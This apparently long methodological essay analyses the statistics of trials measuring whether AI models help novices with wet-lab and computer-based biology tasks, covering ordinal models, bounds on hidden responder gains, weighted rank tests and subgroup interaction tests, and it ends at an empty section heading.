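Recording only success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail. Someone who never began DNA assembly and someone who got one of two products right both count as failures. Hong and colleagues therefore divided each of the four tasks after pipetting into steps and recorded the furthest step each participant reached.

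They analysed these scores with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each step k in a task, the model is

log(P(reaches step k) / P(does not reach step k)) = aₖ + b × AI

where AI is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 for everyone else. The numbers aₖ describe how hard it is to get to each step. The number b describes the effect of AI and is the same at every step. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, the factor by which AI multiplies the odds of getting at least that far.

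An odds ratio of 1.5, for example, would raise a 40% chance of reaching an early step to 50%, but a 3% chance of reaching the last step only to 4.4%. The early difference is much easier to detect, and the model gains power by applying the effect estimated from it to the last step as well. The model also counts each participant only once per task, so it summarizes the results better than 22 separate comparisons.

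The probability that AI improved progress ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. Because the researchers used weak prior assumptions, these percentages correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04. The evidence favors AI in all four tasks, but it is not strong in most of them.

The model's main assumption, a constant odds ratio, also fits DNA assembly badly. The AI group led at every step of that task except the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio averages the early lead with the final deficit and favors the AI group. It describes progress fairly but would be misleading as an estimate of how AI affects completion.

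### What a lead at 21 of 22 steps is worth

For each of 21 of the 22 steps in the paper, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step. The Active Site post about the trial gives the count as 16 of 17. The two counts almost certainly describe the same data, because the paper's 22 steps cover four tasks, and 17 of them belong to the three core tasks. The exception in both counts is the last step of DNA assembly.

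The 22 steps depend on one another, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. This makes a lead at 21 or more steps more likely to happen by luck than if the steps were separate coin tosses, when it would happen about once in 180,000 trials. Suppose that 80 people in one group and 64 in the other begin a task, and that half of those remaining pass each later step. The counts are then 80, 40, 20, 10 in the first group and 64, 32, 16, 8 in the second. The first group leads at all four steps, although its members were better only at getting started.

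Getting started may well account for part of the AI group's lead. Four of the 22 steps only required participants to report that they had begun a task, and another three only required them to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In DNA assembly, participants with AI made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. Helping people overcome their reluctance to begin is useful, and could matter a lot to a nervous beginner, but it is different from helping them do the work.

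Counting tasks is a more sensible way to judge how surprising the pattern is. If the result of each task were down to chance, the AI group would lead in all four about one time in 16. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the same 153 people did all the tasks, and a slightly more able AI group would do a little better at everything. The two groups were similar on most measures taken before the trial, but 12 people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the other group.

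The researchers also chose the 22 steps after the fact. In advance, they had registered only one milestone per task, which marked partial success. The AI group was ahead on three of the four milestones after pipetting. On the fourth, in virus production, ten people in each group succeeded, so the slightly larger AI group had a marginally lower success rate. The later list of steps replaces this milestone with an easier criterion, on which the AI group was ahead. Adding the original milestone to the list would have produced a second exception.

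AI probably did help novices get further, and the registered milestones, which nobody could have chosen to suit the data, mostly point the same way. But 21 out of 22 is much weaker evidence than it appears, and a similar count in a future trial should persuade people only if the researchers fix the steps beforehand.

### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even without completion, since people who reach a late step may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, and an attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. The milestones allow a rough check because they show how many people went on to complete each task.

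| Task | Reached milestone: with AI | Reached milestone: internet only | Completed: with AI | Completed: internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| DNA assembly | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| RNA measurement | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

In cell culture, nearly everyone who reached the milestone finished the task, and the AI group stayed ahead. In DNA assembly, 14 of the 18 people who reached the milestone without AI finished, compared with 12 of the 22 who reached it with AI. The pattern was similar but weaker in RNA measurement, where 5 of the 7 who reached the milestone without AI finished, compared with 8 of the 14 with AI. People could complete the virus production task without reaching its milestone, which measured something different from the final criterion.

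The difference in DNA assembly could be due to luck, because the numbers are small. Or AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, after which they needed more help than it could give. It may also have made the last part harder. In the participants' chat logs, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. Whatever the reason, a 20% increase in the number of people who get halfway may not lead to a 20% increase in the number who finish.

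The order of the tasks creates a similar problem for virus production, because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt it. The AI group had 14 successes and the internet-only group had nine. Among those who passed cell culture, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet-only group produced the virus. At the internet-only group's rate, the AI group would have had about 11 successes, so roughly half of its lead came from having more people eligible to attempt the task.

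That part of the lead still counts as an effect of AI, because AI may have helped people get through cell culture, but it isn't evidence that AI helps with virus production itself. The distinction matters for deciding which step to protect. Participants also chose how to divide their time, and the tasks became available on different dates. Anyone who spent more time on one task because of AI had less time for the others, which makes the results for single tasks harder to interpret than the result for the whole sequence.

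A trial could avoid some of this by letting everyone attempt each task from a standard starting point, whether or not they had succeeded at the previous one. Researchers could then cleanly measure how much AI helps at each step, but they would no longer observe anyone working through the whole chain. To measure both, they would need to recruit participants for each.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

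*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found much larger effects with models of about the same age. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest problem.

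The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

The average also covers very different results:

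| Problems | Mean score, internet only | Mean score, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Coding task that defeated both groups | 0% | 0% |

The long design task produced a null result overall, but people with AI did better on one of its six parts and people without AI did better on three others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no overall difference because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The instructions for human participants accidentally left out part of the last question, so this task's result deserves less weight than the others.

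The zeros on the last coding task show a different way to miss a gain. If a task is so hard that nobody scores, researchers cannot tell whether AI brought people closer to a solution. Low completion rates caused the same problem in the laboratory, and partial scores might have helped here too.

Ten people in the study, none of them scientists by training, answered all the written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and design tasks, usually one task each. The written results cover a wide range of questions but only ten people, so they provide little information about how gains vary across the public.

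Part of the contrast with the laboratory trial comes from scoring. Zhang and colleagues scored most questions separately, so a wrong answer to one did not prevent a right answer to the next. At the rates for virology troubleshooting, and if answers were independent, the chance of getting four in a row right would be about 0.6% with AI and almost zero without it. A trial that recorded only whether people got all four right would need about 1,300 people per group to detect a fivefold improvement on each question.

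This can't be the whole explanation, because the gains on individual tasks were also smaller in the laboratory. The evidence of a benefit was strongest for cell culture, where the odds ratio was about 1.8.

The laboratory results don't fit well with another possible explanation, that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. The AI group did comparatively well at cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It did worst at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing sequences and choosing materials.

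A better explanation may be that experts had already written out the computer-based problems as questions. This made it easy to ask a model directly for an answer, as about 80% of the AI users in that study did. In the laboratory, a beginner with a dish of dying cells first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to help. Photographs could have made this easier, but 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded one.

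Even with ready-made questions, people often got less from the models than the models could provide. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI scored 25% on a set of questions about laboratory technique, while the best model working alone scored 49%. METR similarly notes that the laboratory trial measured the models' abilities and the participants' skill at using them together. If the participants' skill was the main limit, those who used AI well should have gained more than the rest, but the trial's subgroup tests did not identify any group that clearly did.

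## Calculating how large a hidden gain could be

Some group in the trial may have gained a great deal even though no subgroup test detected the gain. The trial's results still limit how large that gain could have been, and simple arithmetic gives the limit.

### From the average effect to a minority's gain

Call the people with large individual effects responders. The average effect is then

average effect = s × g + (1 − s) × r

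where s is the share of participants who are responders, g is their average gain, and r is the average effect on everyone else. In the hypothetical trial, where 5% of people gained 4 points, that is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.2.

In the wet-laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the effect on completing all three core tasks ran from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Suppose AI raised the chance of finishing from almost zero to 40% for one novice in ten and did nothing for the others. The average would rise by about 4 points, which is inside the interval, so the trial cannot rule out a hidden gain of this size.

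If AI had no effect on the others, the responders' average gain could be at most 6.9 points divided by their share of the participants. The limit is 69 points if responders are a tenth of the participants, about 35 if they are a fifth, and about 14 if they are half. If they are less than 6.9% of the participants, the interval sets no limit, because the average would stay inside it even if each responder gained 100 points.

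These figures assume that r is zero. If AI made some people fail, their losses would offset the responders' gains, and those gains could be larger than calculated. The success rates in the two groups limit how much larger.

### Limits for a yes-or-no outcome

When the outcome is success or failure, everyone belongs to one of four types:

| | Would succeed without AI | Would fail without AI |
|---|---|---|
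| **Would succeed with AI** | Always succeeds | Succeeds only because of AI |
| **Would fail with AI** | Fails only because of AI | Never succeeds |

The success rate is p₁ with AI and p₀ without it. The people who succeed with AI are either people who would also succeed without it or people who succeed only because of it. So the share who succeed only because of AI is p₁ minus the share who would succeed either way.

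A trial does not measure the share who always succeed, but that share cannot be larger than p₁ or p₀. It also cannot be smaller than p₁ + p₀ − 1, because two groups that add up to more than 100% of the people must overlap. Subtracting the largest and smallest possible values from p₁ gives

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who succeed only because of AI ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The share of people who succeed because of AI cannot exceed p₁, the share who succeed with it, or 1 − p₀, the share who would fail without it. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) applies the same reasoning, known as the Fréchet inequalities, to outcomes with three levels.

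In the wet-laboratory trial, p₁ was 5.2% and p₀ was 6.6%. If these rates were exact, between 0 and 5.2% of participants would finish only because of AI. Here are the limits for each task, again treating the observed rates as exact:

| Task | Lowest possible share who succeed only because of AI | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 4.2% | 22.4% |
| Cell culture | 13.6% | 44.7% |
| DNA assembly | 0% | 15.6% |
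| Virus production | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 0% | 5.2% |

The limits are widest for cell culture, the task with success rates closest to 50%. AI could have caused 45% of participants to succeed at that task if it had also caused 31% to fail. Few participants completed the whole sequence, which removed most of the trial's statistical power but also makes the upper limit on hidden gains in completion much lower. If half of each group had finished, the average effect would also have been zero, but up to half of the participants could have finished because of AI.

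The observed rates are subject to sampling error. The upper limit for completion is the AI group's success rate, and four successes among 77 people give a 95% Wilson interval of 2.0% to 12.6%. Wilson intervals work well when successes are rare, and Hong and colleagues also used them for the success rate in each group. With this error included, up to about 12.6% of people like the participants could succeed because of AI.

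The same figure limits the responders' gains when AI harms others. A responder's success rate cannot rise by more than the rate it reaches, so s × g cannot exceed p₁:

| Responders' share of participants | Largest average gain if AI does not affect the others | Largest average gain if AI may harm the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | 69 points | No limit |
| 20% | 35 points | 63 points |
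| 50% | 14 points | 25 points |

The null result therefore excludes some large hidden gains. It is hard to reconcile with an AI that enables 25% of novices to finish, even if the same AI makes other novices fail. But it is compatible with one that enables 5% to finish.

Only four of the 77 people who had AI finished, so at most four finished because of AI. This limit involves no sampling error. *Attributing effects* (2012) builds randomization tests around counts like the number who finished because of AI, since the usual assumption that a treatment adds the same amount to everybody's outcome makes no sense when the outcome is yes or no.

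A larger trial would shrink the sampling error, but it would not remove the gap between 0 and 5.2%. Even with a million participants and the same success rates, AI could have made 1.4% fail and affected no one else, or it could have caused every success in the AI group. If we assume that AI never makes anyone fail, the gap closes, and the share who succeed because of AI is exactly p₁ − p₀. That assumption is doubtful because the models in the trial often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences.

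These limits apply only to people like those in the trial and to the outcome used to calculate them. A limit calculated for finishing within eight weeks, for example, doesn't apply to finishing within a year or to getting halfway.

### Limits for scores

A similar calculation works for scores. Suppose researchers want to know how many people gained more than 3 points in the hypothetical trial, where unaided scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Assume the scores follow a bell curve and the responders are spread evenly over the range of ability.

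About 74% of people with AI score 11.5 or less, and about 77% of people without it score at least 8.5. These percentages add up to 151%, so at least 51% of people would score 11.5 or less with AI and at least 8.5 without it. These people cannot have gained more than 3 points from AI, so at most 49% of people can have gained more than that.

The cutoff of 11.5 gives the tightest limit in this example. In general, let F₁(y) be the share of the AI group that scores y or less, and let L₀(y) be the share of the internet-only group that scores below y. For gains of more than d points, and trying every cutoff y,

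highest possible share = 1 − max[F₁(y) − L₀(y − d)]

lowest possible share = max[L₀(y − d) − F₁(y)]

A negative maximum counts as zero. These are the Makarov bounds, named after one of the two mathematicians who in 1982 independently answered Kolmogorov's question about sums of random variables. Fan and Park applied them to treatment effects in 2010.

In the example, the true share who gained more than 3 points is 5%, but the limits on that share are 0% and 49%. They would be this wide even with unlimited data, because we can't observe what each person would have scored in the other group. Limits are also wide in real studies. For example, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) calculates that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited on one outcome. Even the lower limit means that more than a quarter of borrowers gained something, whatever the pattern of individual effects.

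A narrower answer requires an assumption. Researchers often assume rank invariance, which means that a person who would be at the 60th percentile without the treatment would also be at the 60th percentile with it. Each person's effect is then the difference between the two groups at that person's percentile. In the hypothetical trial, the 99th percentile is about 1.3 points higher with AI than without it, so under rank invariance hardly anyone would have gained more than 1.3 points, but five people actually gained 4. Rank invariance is a particularly bad assumption for finding a hidden minority, because a few people who gain a lot overtake others in the ranking.

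Zhang and Richardson found that Fan and Park's version of the formula gives limits that are too wide when several people can have the same score, as happens with almost any marking scheme. In their example, 50% of people score at the top of three levels without treatment, and 70% score at the bottom with it. At least 20% of people must therefore have fallen from top to bottom, but Fan and Park's formula gives a minimum of zero.

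The mistake can be very large for yes-or-no outcomes. In the wet-laboratory trial, the older formula would allow up to 98.6% of participants to have finished only because of AI, although only 5.2% of the AI group finished. The formula above avoids this by counting people who score below y − d, rather than at or below it. The older form still appears in papers such as *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022), so it is worth checking which version a ready-made program uses.

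*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) also cites Zhang and Richardson for the concern that the other half of Fan and Park's formula might be invalid. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and Richardson raise that possibility and then prove that this half is correct.

The limits also apply to only one size of gain at a time. A pattern of individual effects that puts as many people as possible above 3 points may not put as many as possible above 1 point. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) notes that treating a whole curve of Makarov limits as one possible pattern of effects would give the wrong average effect. This is not a problem for a study in which only one threshold matters.

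### Narrowing the limits with baseline measurements

Measurements taken before the trial can narrow the limits, because researchers can calculate limits separately for people with similar baseline results and then average them. Suppose that half of the participants succeed in both the AI group and the control group, so that up to 50% of people might succeed only because of AI. A test given beforehand divides the participants into a strong half, with a 90% success rate in both groups, and a weak half, with a 10% success rate in both. At most 10% of the strong half can owe their success to AI, because only 10% would have failed without it. The limit for the weak half is also 10%, because only 10% of them succeed with AI. The overall limit therefore falls from 50% to 10%.

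The lower limit can also rise. If AI raised the success rate by 10 percentage points in one half and lowered it by 10 in the other, the average effect would be zero, but at least 10% of the first half, or 5% of everyone, would succeed because of AI.

For the scores in the hypothetical trial, the benefit depends on how closely a pre-test predicts the final score without AI:

| Correlation between pre-test and unaided score | Highest possible share who gained more than 3 points |
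|---|---|
| No pre-test | 49% |
| 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.87 | 18% |

A correlation of 0.7 is good for a short test, and 0.87 is about the best a researcher could hope for. Even at 0.87, the upper limit is more than three times the true share of 5%.

Baseline measurements would help less with completion in the wet-laboratory trial. With a yes-or-no outcome, they lower the upper limit only if they separate people for whom p₁ + p₀ is above 100% from people for whom it is below. Only about 6% of all participants finished, so the measurements would have to identify a group of novices who would probably finish anyway. Prior biology experience and nonverbal reasoning are unlikely to identify them, and dividing nine finishers among several groups would add a lot of sampling error.

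### Comparing how widely scores vary

The limits describe how large a hidden gain could be, but the same scores can also provide evidence that there is one. An AI that adds the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the spread of the scores, so a difference in spread between the two groups is evidence that individual effects differ.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, obeys the formula

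variance with AI = variance without AI + variance of individual effects + 2 × covariance of effects and unaided scores

The covariance is positive if stronger participants gain more and negative if weaker ones do. In the hypothetical trial it is zero, because the responders are spread evenly among stronger and weaker participants. The variance of the individual effects is 0.76, so the variance of the scores rises from 4 to 4.76. With 100 people per group, a standard test comparing the two variances would have about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 10% for the average effect.

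Equal variances don't show that everyone gained the same amount. Suppose half of the participants would score 8 without AI and half would score 12, and AI moves each person to the other score. Everyone's score changes by 4 points, but the overall distribution, including its average and variance, stays the same, so no comparison of the two groups' scores could detect the effect, however large the trial. This example is extreme, but an AI that mostly helps weak participants would produce a milder version, because raising low scores brings them closer to the rest and offsets some of the spread added by unequal gains.

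Unequal variances can also occur without a hidden gain. They can result from losses, or from a test that leaves more room for differences at high scores than at low ones. The usual statistical test for unequal variances also assumes normally distributed scores, and a few outliers can produce a false positive.

For a yes-or-no outcome, comparing variances adds no information beyond comparing success rates, because the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate.

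### Giving more weight to the top scores

If only a few people gain, but they gain a lot, many of them should score near the top of the group. A test that focuses on the highest scores may therefore detect their gains when a test of the average does not.

The standard rank test, the Wilcoxon test, ranks all participants from lowest to highest score and adds up the ranks of those with AI. Moving up one place counts the same anywhere in the order. In *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007), Rosenbaum proposed using weights from earlier work by Stephenson and Ghosh, which hardly change among the low scores and then rise steeply. This is equivalent to taking every possible group of, say, five participants and counting the groups in which someone with AI has the best score.

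This invented dataset has ten people in each group:

| Group | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 20, 25, 29, 33, 36, 68, 72, 75, 79, 83 | 52 |
| Internet only | 38, 41, 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56, 59, 62 | 50 |

The means differ by 2 points, with a p-value of about 0.8. The Wilcoxon test doesn't detect a difference either, because the people with AI hold the five lowest and the five highest ranks, which add up to 105, exactly the average expected by chance.

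There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 people, and someone with AI has the best score in 12,502 of them. If AI had no effect, that number would average 7,752, or half of the total. To get a p-value, researchers can go through all 184,756 ways of choosing which ten people had AI and count how often the number is at least 12,502. This happens in 3.2% of them, so the one-sided p-value is 0.032.

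Comparing variances would also detect this pattern, since the variance is more than ten times as large with AI. But either gains or losses could increase the variance, whereas the weighted rank test responds to high scores among people with AI.

Groups of two give almost the same test as Wilcoxon's, and larger groups put more weight on the highest scores. Conover and Salsburg found in 1988 that the best size was between five and six when only a small fraction of people respond, according to Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*. Caughey and colleagues suggest ten, based on simulations with 120 participants. In those simulations, the Wilcoxon test and the difference in means had almost no power to find gains when the average effect was zero or negative, but the weighted test could find them if individual effects varied enough. With very large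 groups, the weighted test lost much of its power when there was a single outlier unrelated to the treatment. Researchers should choose the group size before they see the scores.

### Counting the people who gained

A rank test normally gives only a p-value for the hypothesis that AI affected no one. Rejecting that hypothesis is not very interesting, because AI probably affected somebody. Caughey and colleagues proved that for many common tests, the same p-value is also valid for the broader hypothesis that nobody gained but some people may have lost. A low p-value is therefore evidence that at least one person gained.

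They also extended the method to the number of people who gained more than a chosen amount. To test whether at most k people gained more than c points:

1. Take the k highest scores in the AI group and move them to the bottom of the ranking, as if AI were responsible for all of those people's success.
2. Subtract c from every other score in the AI group.
3. Repeat the rank test. If people with AI still have too many of the top places, reject the hypothesis and conclude that more than k people gained more than c points.

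Moving the best scores to the bottom is the worst case for the test. If the result is significant even then, no choice of k responders could explain it.

A simple test from the same family illustrates the calculation. Researchers decide in advance to count how many of the top four scores belong to people with AI. If AI had no effect, there would be a 4.3% chance of all four coming from the AI group. In the dataset above, the top four scores are 83, 79, 75 and 72, all from the AI group, so at least one person gained.

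To test whether at most one person gained more than 5 points, we move the 83 to the bottom and subtract 5 from the other scores in the AI group. The highest four are now 74, 70, 67 and 63, which still beat the best score without AI, 62. The p-value is again 0.043, so at least two people gained more than 5 points. The same procedure cannot show that a third person did, because with the 83 and the 79 both at the bottom, only three people with AI can be among the top four, and the p-value rises to 0.29.

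To find a lower bound on the largest single gain, researchers subtract c from all ten AI scores, without moving any to the bottom, and increase c until the result stops being significant. The fourth-highest score, 72, stays above 62 until c reaches 10, so at least one person gained 10 points or more. All of these claims hold simultaneously at the 95% level, without a correction for multiple tests, if the researchers used the same test throughout.

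"At least two people" means two of all 20 participants, including those who did not have AI but would have gained from it. The method does not identify which participants they are, because someone who scored 83 with AI might have scored 83 without it. The true number may be much larger than two, because the method gives only a lower limit.

A simulation by Caughey and colleagues shows how cautious that lower limit is. Of 120 people, 95% gained 2 points and the other 5% lost 50, so the average effect was negative. The 90% lower limit for the number who gained averaged about 36 people, far below the true number of 114. That limit is still much more informative than the average, which suggests the treatment does harm.

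They also applied the method to real data on shoe workers exposed to benzene, a toxic solvent. They matched 20 workers with 20 similar people who had not been exposed, and measured the percentage of cells with one kind of chromosome damage. They concluded with 90% confidence that benzene would increase this percentage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by more than 5 percentage points in at least nine. The average difference was already obvious in these data, but the method also showed that the harm extended beyond one or two people. Exposure was not random, so the conclusion also depends on whether the matching made the groups comparable.

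In a randomized uplift study, the method needs fewer assumptions than most. It assumes that every participant was equally likely to get AI and that one person's score doesn't depend on whether someone else had it. The second assumption would fail if participants shared a good chatbot answer with a friend in the other group. The method doesn't require normally distributed scores or a large sample.

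### Why a failed test is weak evidence

These tests can find a minority that the average hides, but they often miss it. In the hypothetical trial, a one-sided test of the means has about a 17% chance of a significant result. The weighted rank test with groups of ten raises this only to about 23%, because many unaided participants also get high scores. A responder who goes from 6 to 10 ends up only average, and so contributes little to a test based mainly on high scores.

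The better test would give a non-significant result about 77% of the time if the five responders existed and 95% of the time if nobody gained. A non-significant result should therefore reduce the odds that the responders exist by only about a fifth. Someone who put the probability at 50% before the test should still put it at about 45% afterwards.

A hidden gain is much easier to detect if it is large compared with the normal spread of scores. In a trial where almost nobody gets past the second of ten steps without AI, five people who reach the ninth with it would stand out. The weighted test would be far more likely to detect gains like these, and a failure to detect any would be stronger evidence that there were none.

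Rank tests can be useless when the outcome is only success or failure, because they can then only compare the numbers of successes. In the wet-laboratory trial, fewer people finished in the AI group than in the internet-only group, so no version of these tests could find responders in the completion data. Using the furthest step each participant reached would give the tests more values to rank, although many participants would tie. Caughey and colleagues' method breaks ties at random, which keeps the test valid but reduces its power.

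## Comparing participants by expertise and skill

A rank test can show that some people gained from an AI system, but not which people. To find out, researchers can compare subgroups, which are groups of participants who share a characteristic measured before the study began, such as laboratory experience.

Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical trial had correctly guessed that the five people in every 100 who would gain were exactly those with two years of laboratory experience. They could have compared that subgroup's gain with everyone else's. Even with only five experienced people in each group, they would have had about an 87% chance of finding a significant difference, but only about a 10% chance of finding a significant average effect.

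A vaguer guess is worth much less. In every row of this table, the subgroup contains everyone who would gain, but the larger subgroups also contain people who would not:

| Subgroup's share of participants | Average gain in the subgroup | Chance of detecting a difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 87% |
| 10% | 2 points | 42% |
| 20% | 1 point | 24% |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 10% |

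Researchers would do no better by splitting the participants into more and less experienced halves than by looking only at the average.

### How to compare subgroups

1. Choose two or three subgroups from the threat model. If the worry is a partly trained person who is stuck at one step, compare people who have some training in that step with people who have none. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests of subgroups that do not really differ have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.
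2. Measure the characteristic before assigning anyone to a group. People who have just spent a week working with a chatbot may rate their own skills differently from people who have not.
3. Write down the subgroups, the cutoffs and the outcome before collecting data. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a researcher who gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and arrives at 0.048.
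4. Run an interaction test, which checks whether the AI's effect differs between the subgroups.
5. Report the effect and its interval in every subgroup, including those where nothing happened. Readers who see only the most striking subgroup can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

For a study with experienced and inexperienced participants, the interaction test usually comes from a regression:

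score = a + b × AI + c × experienced + d × AI × experienced

Here "AI" is 1 for people who have the AI and 0 for everyone else, and "experienced" is coded the same way. The AI's effect is b on inexperienced people and b + d on experienced people, so researchers test whether d differs from zero. If they measured experience on a scale, they should normally use the whole scale in the regression. If they split it at the middle instead, they treat someone just above the middle the same as a specialist.

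For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers also have to choose whether to compare effects in odds or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20% among novices and from 50% to 69% among trained people. The odds of success rise by a factor of about 2.25 in both subgroups, so a test based on odds would find no interaction. But the trained people gained 19 percentage points and the novices only 10. The expected-harm sum uses the change in the probability of success, so a study meant to inform it should compare subgroups in percentage points, even if it also reports odds.

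### Significant among experts, not among students

Finding out whether AI helps experts more than students requires an interaction test, which tests the difference between the two groups' gains. Looking at each group's p-value separately can mislead. Suppose experts gain 1.0 points from AI and students gain 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.45. The experts' gain is significant (p = 0.03) and the students' is not (p = 0.18), so a reader might conclude that AI helps experts but not students. But the difference between the gains is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.64 (p = 0.53), so the study provides hardly any evidence that experts gained more.

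Often only one of two subgroups shows a significant effect, even when both gain exactly the same amount. If each subgroup has a 50% chance of a significant result, exactly one will be significant half the time. With 80% power in each subgroup, this still happens 32% of the time. Data Colada suspects that mistaking this pattern for a difference between subgroups is one of the main reasons so many underpowered studies claim to have found interactions.

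The mistake has affected medical care. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a review of trials in spinal cord injury and other fields, describes a 1978 study of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women, and the subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin would not prevent strokes in them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not approve it for women until 1998.

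A subgroup that small was likely to produce a null result anyway. If a trial has 80% power overall and the drug works equally well for everyone, a subgroup with 31% of the patients has only about a 34% chance of a significant result. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it tested a model on a few experts, found no significant gain and concluded that the model was safe when experts use it.

### How many participants an interaction test needs

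Interaction tests avoid this error, but they need a lot of data. Consider a study with N participants, half of whom have AI, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scores. The standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

If half of the participants are experts, the effect among experts depends on only N/4 people with AI and N/4 without it. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 2√2 σ/√N

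The effect among the non-experts has the same standard error. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so the errors in both contribute to it:

√(8σ²/N + 8σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the average effect's. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) starts from this doubling. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many participants as detecting the average effect. Detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many again, or 16 times as many in total.

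An earlier post by Gelman under the same title (2018) considers a study with 80% power to detect an average effect, where the interaction is half as large as that effect. Such a study would detect the interaction only about 11% of the time. Of 1,000 such studies, about 108 would report a significant interaction. About four of those would get its direction wrong, and all 108 would overestimate its size by a factor of at least 2.8, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

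The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half as large as the average effect, and a hidden gain might produce a much larger one. In this table, the average effect is always 1 point:

| Gain among experts | Gain among others | Interaction | Participants needed, compared with detecting the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 16 times as many |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 times as many |
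| 2 | 0 | 2 | The same number |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | A quarter as many |

If only the experts gain, a study large enough to detect the average effect can also detect the interaction. If the experts gain and the other participants lose, the interaction is easier to detect than the average effect. Gelman's number is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between subgroups, but not to stop looking for large ones.

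Neither case helps when the study is too small to detect the average effect. Even after a study has found a gain among experts, it needs far more people to show that others gain less. By Data Colada's calculation, if a two-group study needed 100 people to find an effect, showing that the effect is 70% smaller under other conditions takes 800.

Testing whether AI's effect differs between experts and other participants is harder when the two groups are unequal in size. If experts are a share s of the participants, the standard error of this interaction is 1/√(s(1 − s)) times that of the average effect. The ratio is 2 when half of the participants are experts, 3.3 when a tenth are and 4.6 when a twentieth are. Recruiting a higher proportion of experts than exists in the population reduces the problem.

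### Star signs and aspirin

A large trial with a clear average effect can still produce false subgroups. In the ISIS-2 trial, more than 17,000 people who had had heart attacks received either aspirin or a placebo. After one month, 804 people on aspirin had died (9.4%), compared with 1,016 on the placebo (11.8%). The investigators then divided the patients by star sign:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
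|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes investigators who compared aspirin's effects by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results are. Aspirin seemed to halve the number of deaths among Capricorns and do nothing for Libras and Geminis.

An interaction test alone would not have prevented the mistake. If the patients' birthdays were spread evenly over the year and between the two treatments, an interaction test comparing Libras and Geminis with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.01. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of 12, and on average about 0.7 of those pairs would reach a p-value this low by chance, so a p-value of 0.01 for the most extreme pair is weak evidence of a real difference. An interaction test is valid only if the researchers chose the subgroups without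 looking at the results, or corrected for all the subgroups they could have chosen.

Star signs give no reason to expect aspirin to work differently, so the best estimate of its effect on people born under Libra is its average effect on everyone. Some statisticians would apply the same rule to any subgroup, but in an uplift study this could mean assuming that the gain the researchers are looking for doesn't exist. There are good reasons to expect a chatbot to help a trained biologist differently from a beginner. A sensible compromise is to move each subgroup's estimate part of the way towards the average, and to move it further when the subgroup is small or the reason for expecting a difference is weak.

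### The wet-laboratory trial's subgroup tests

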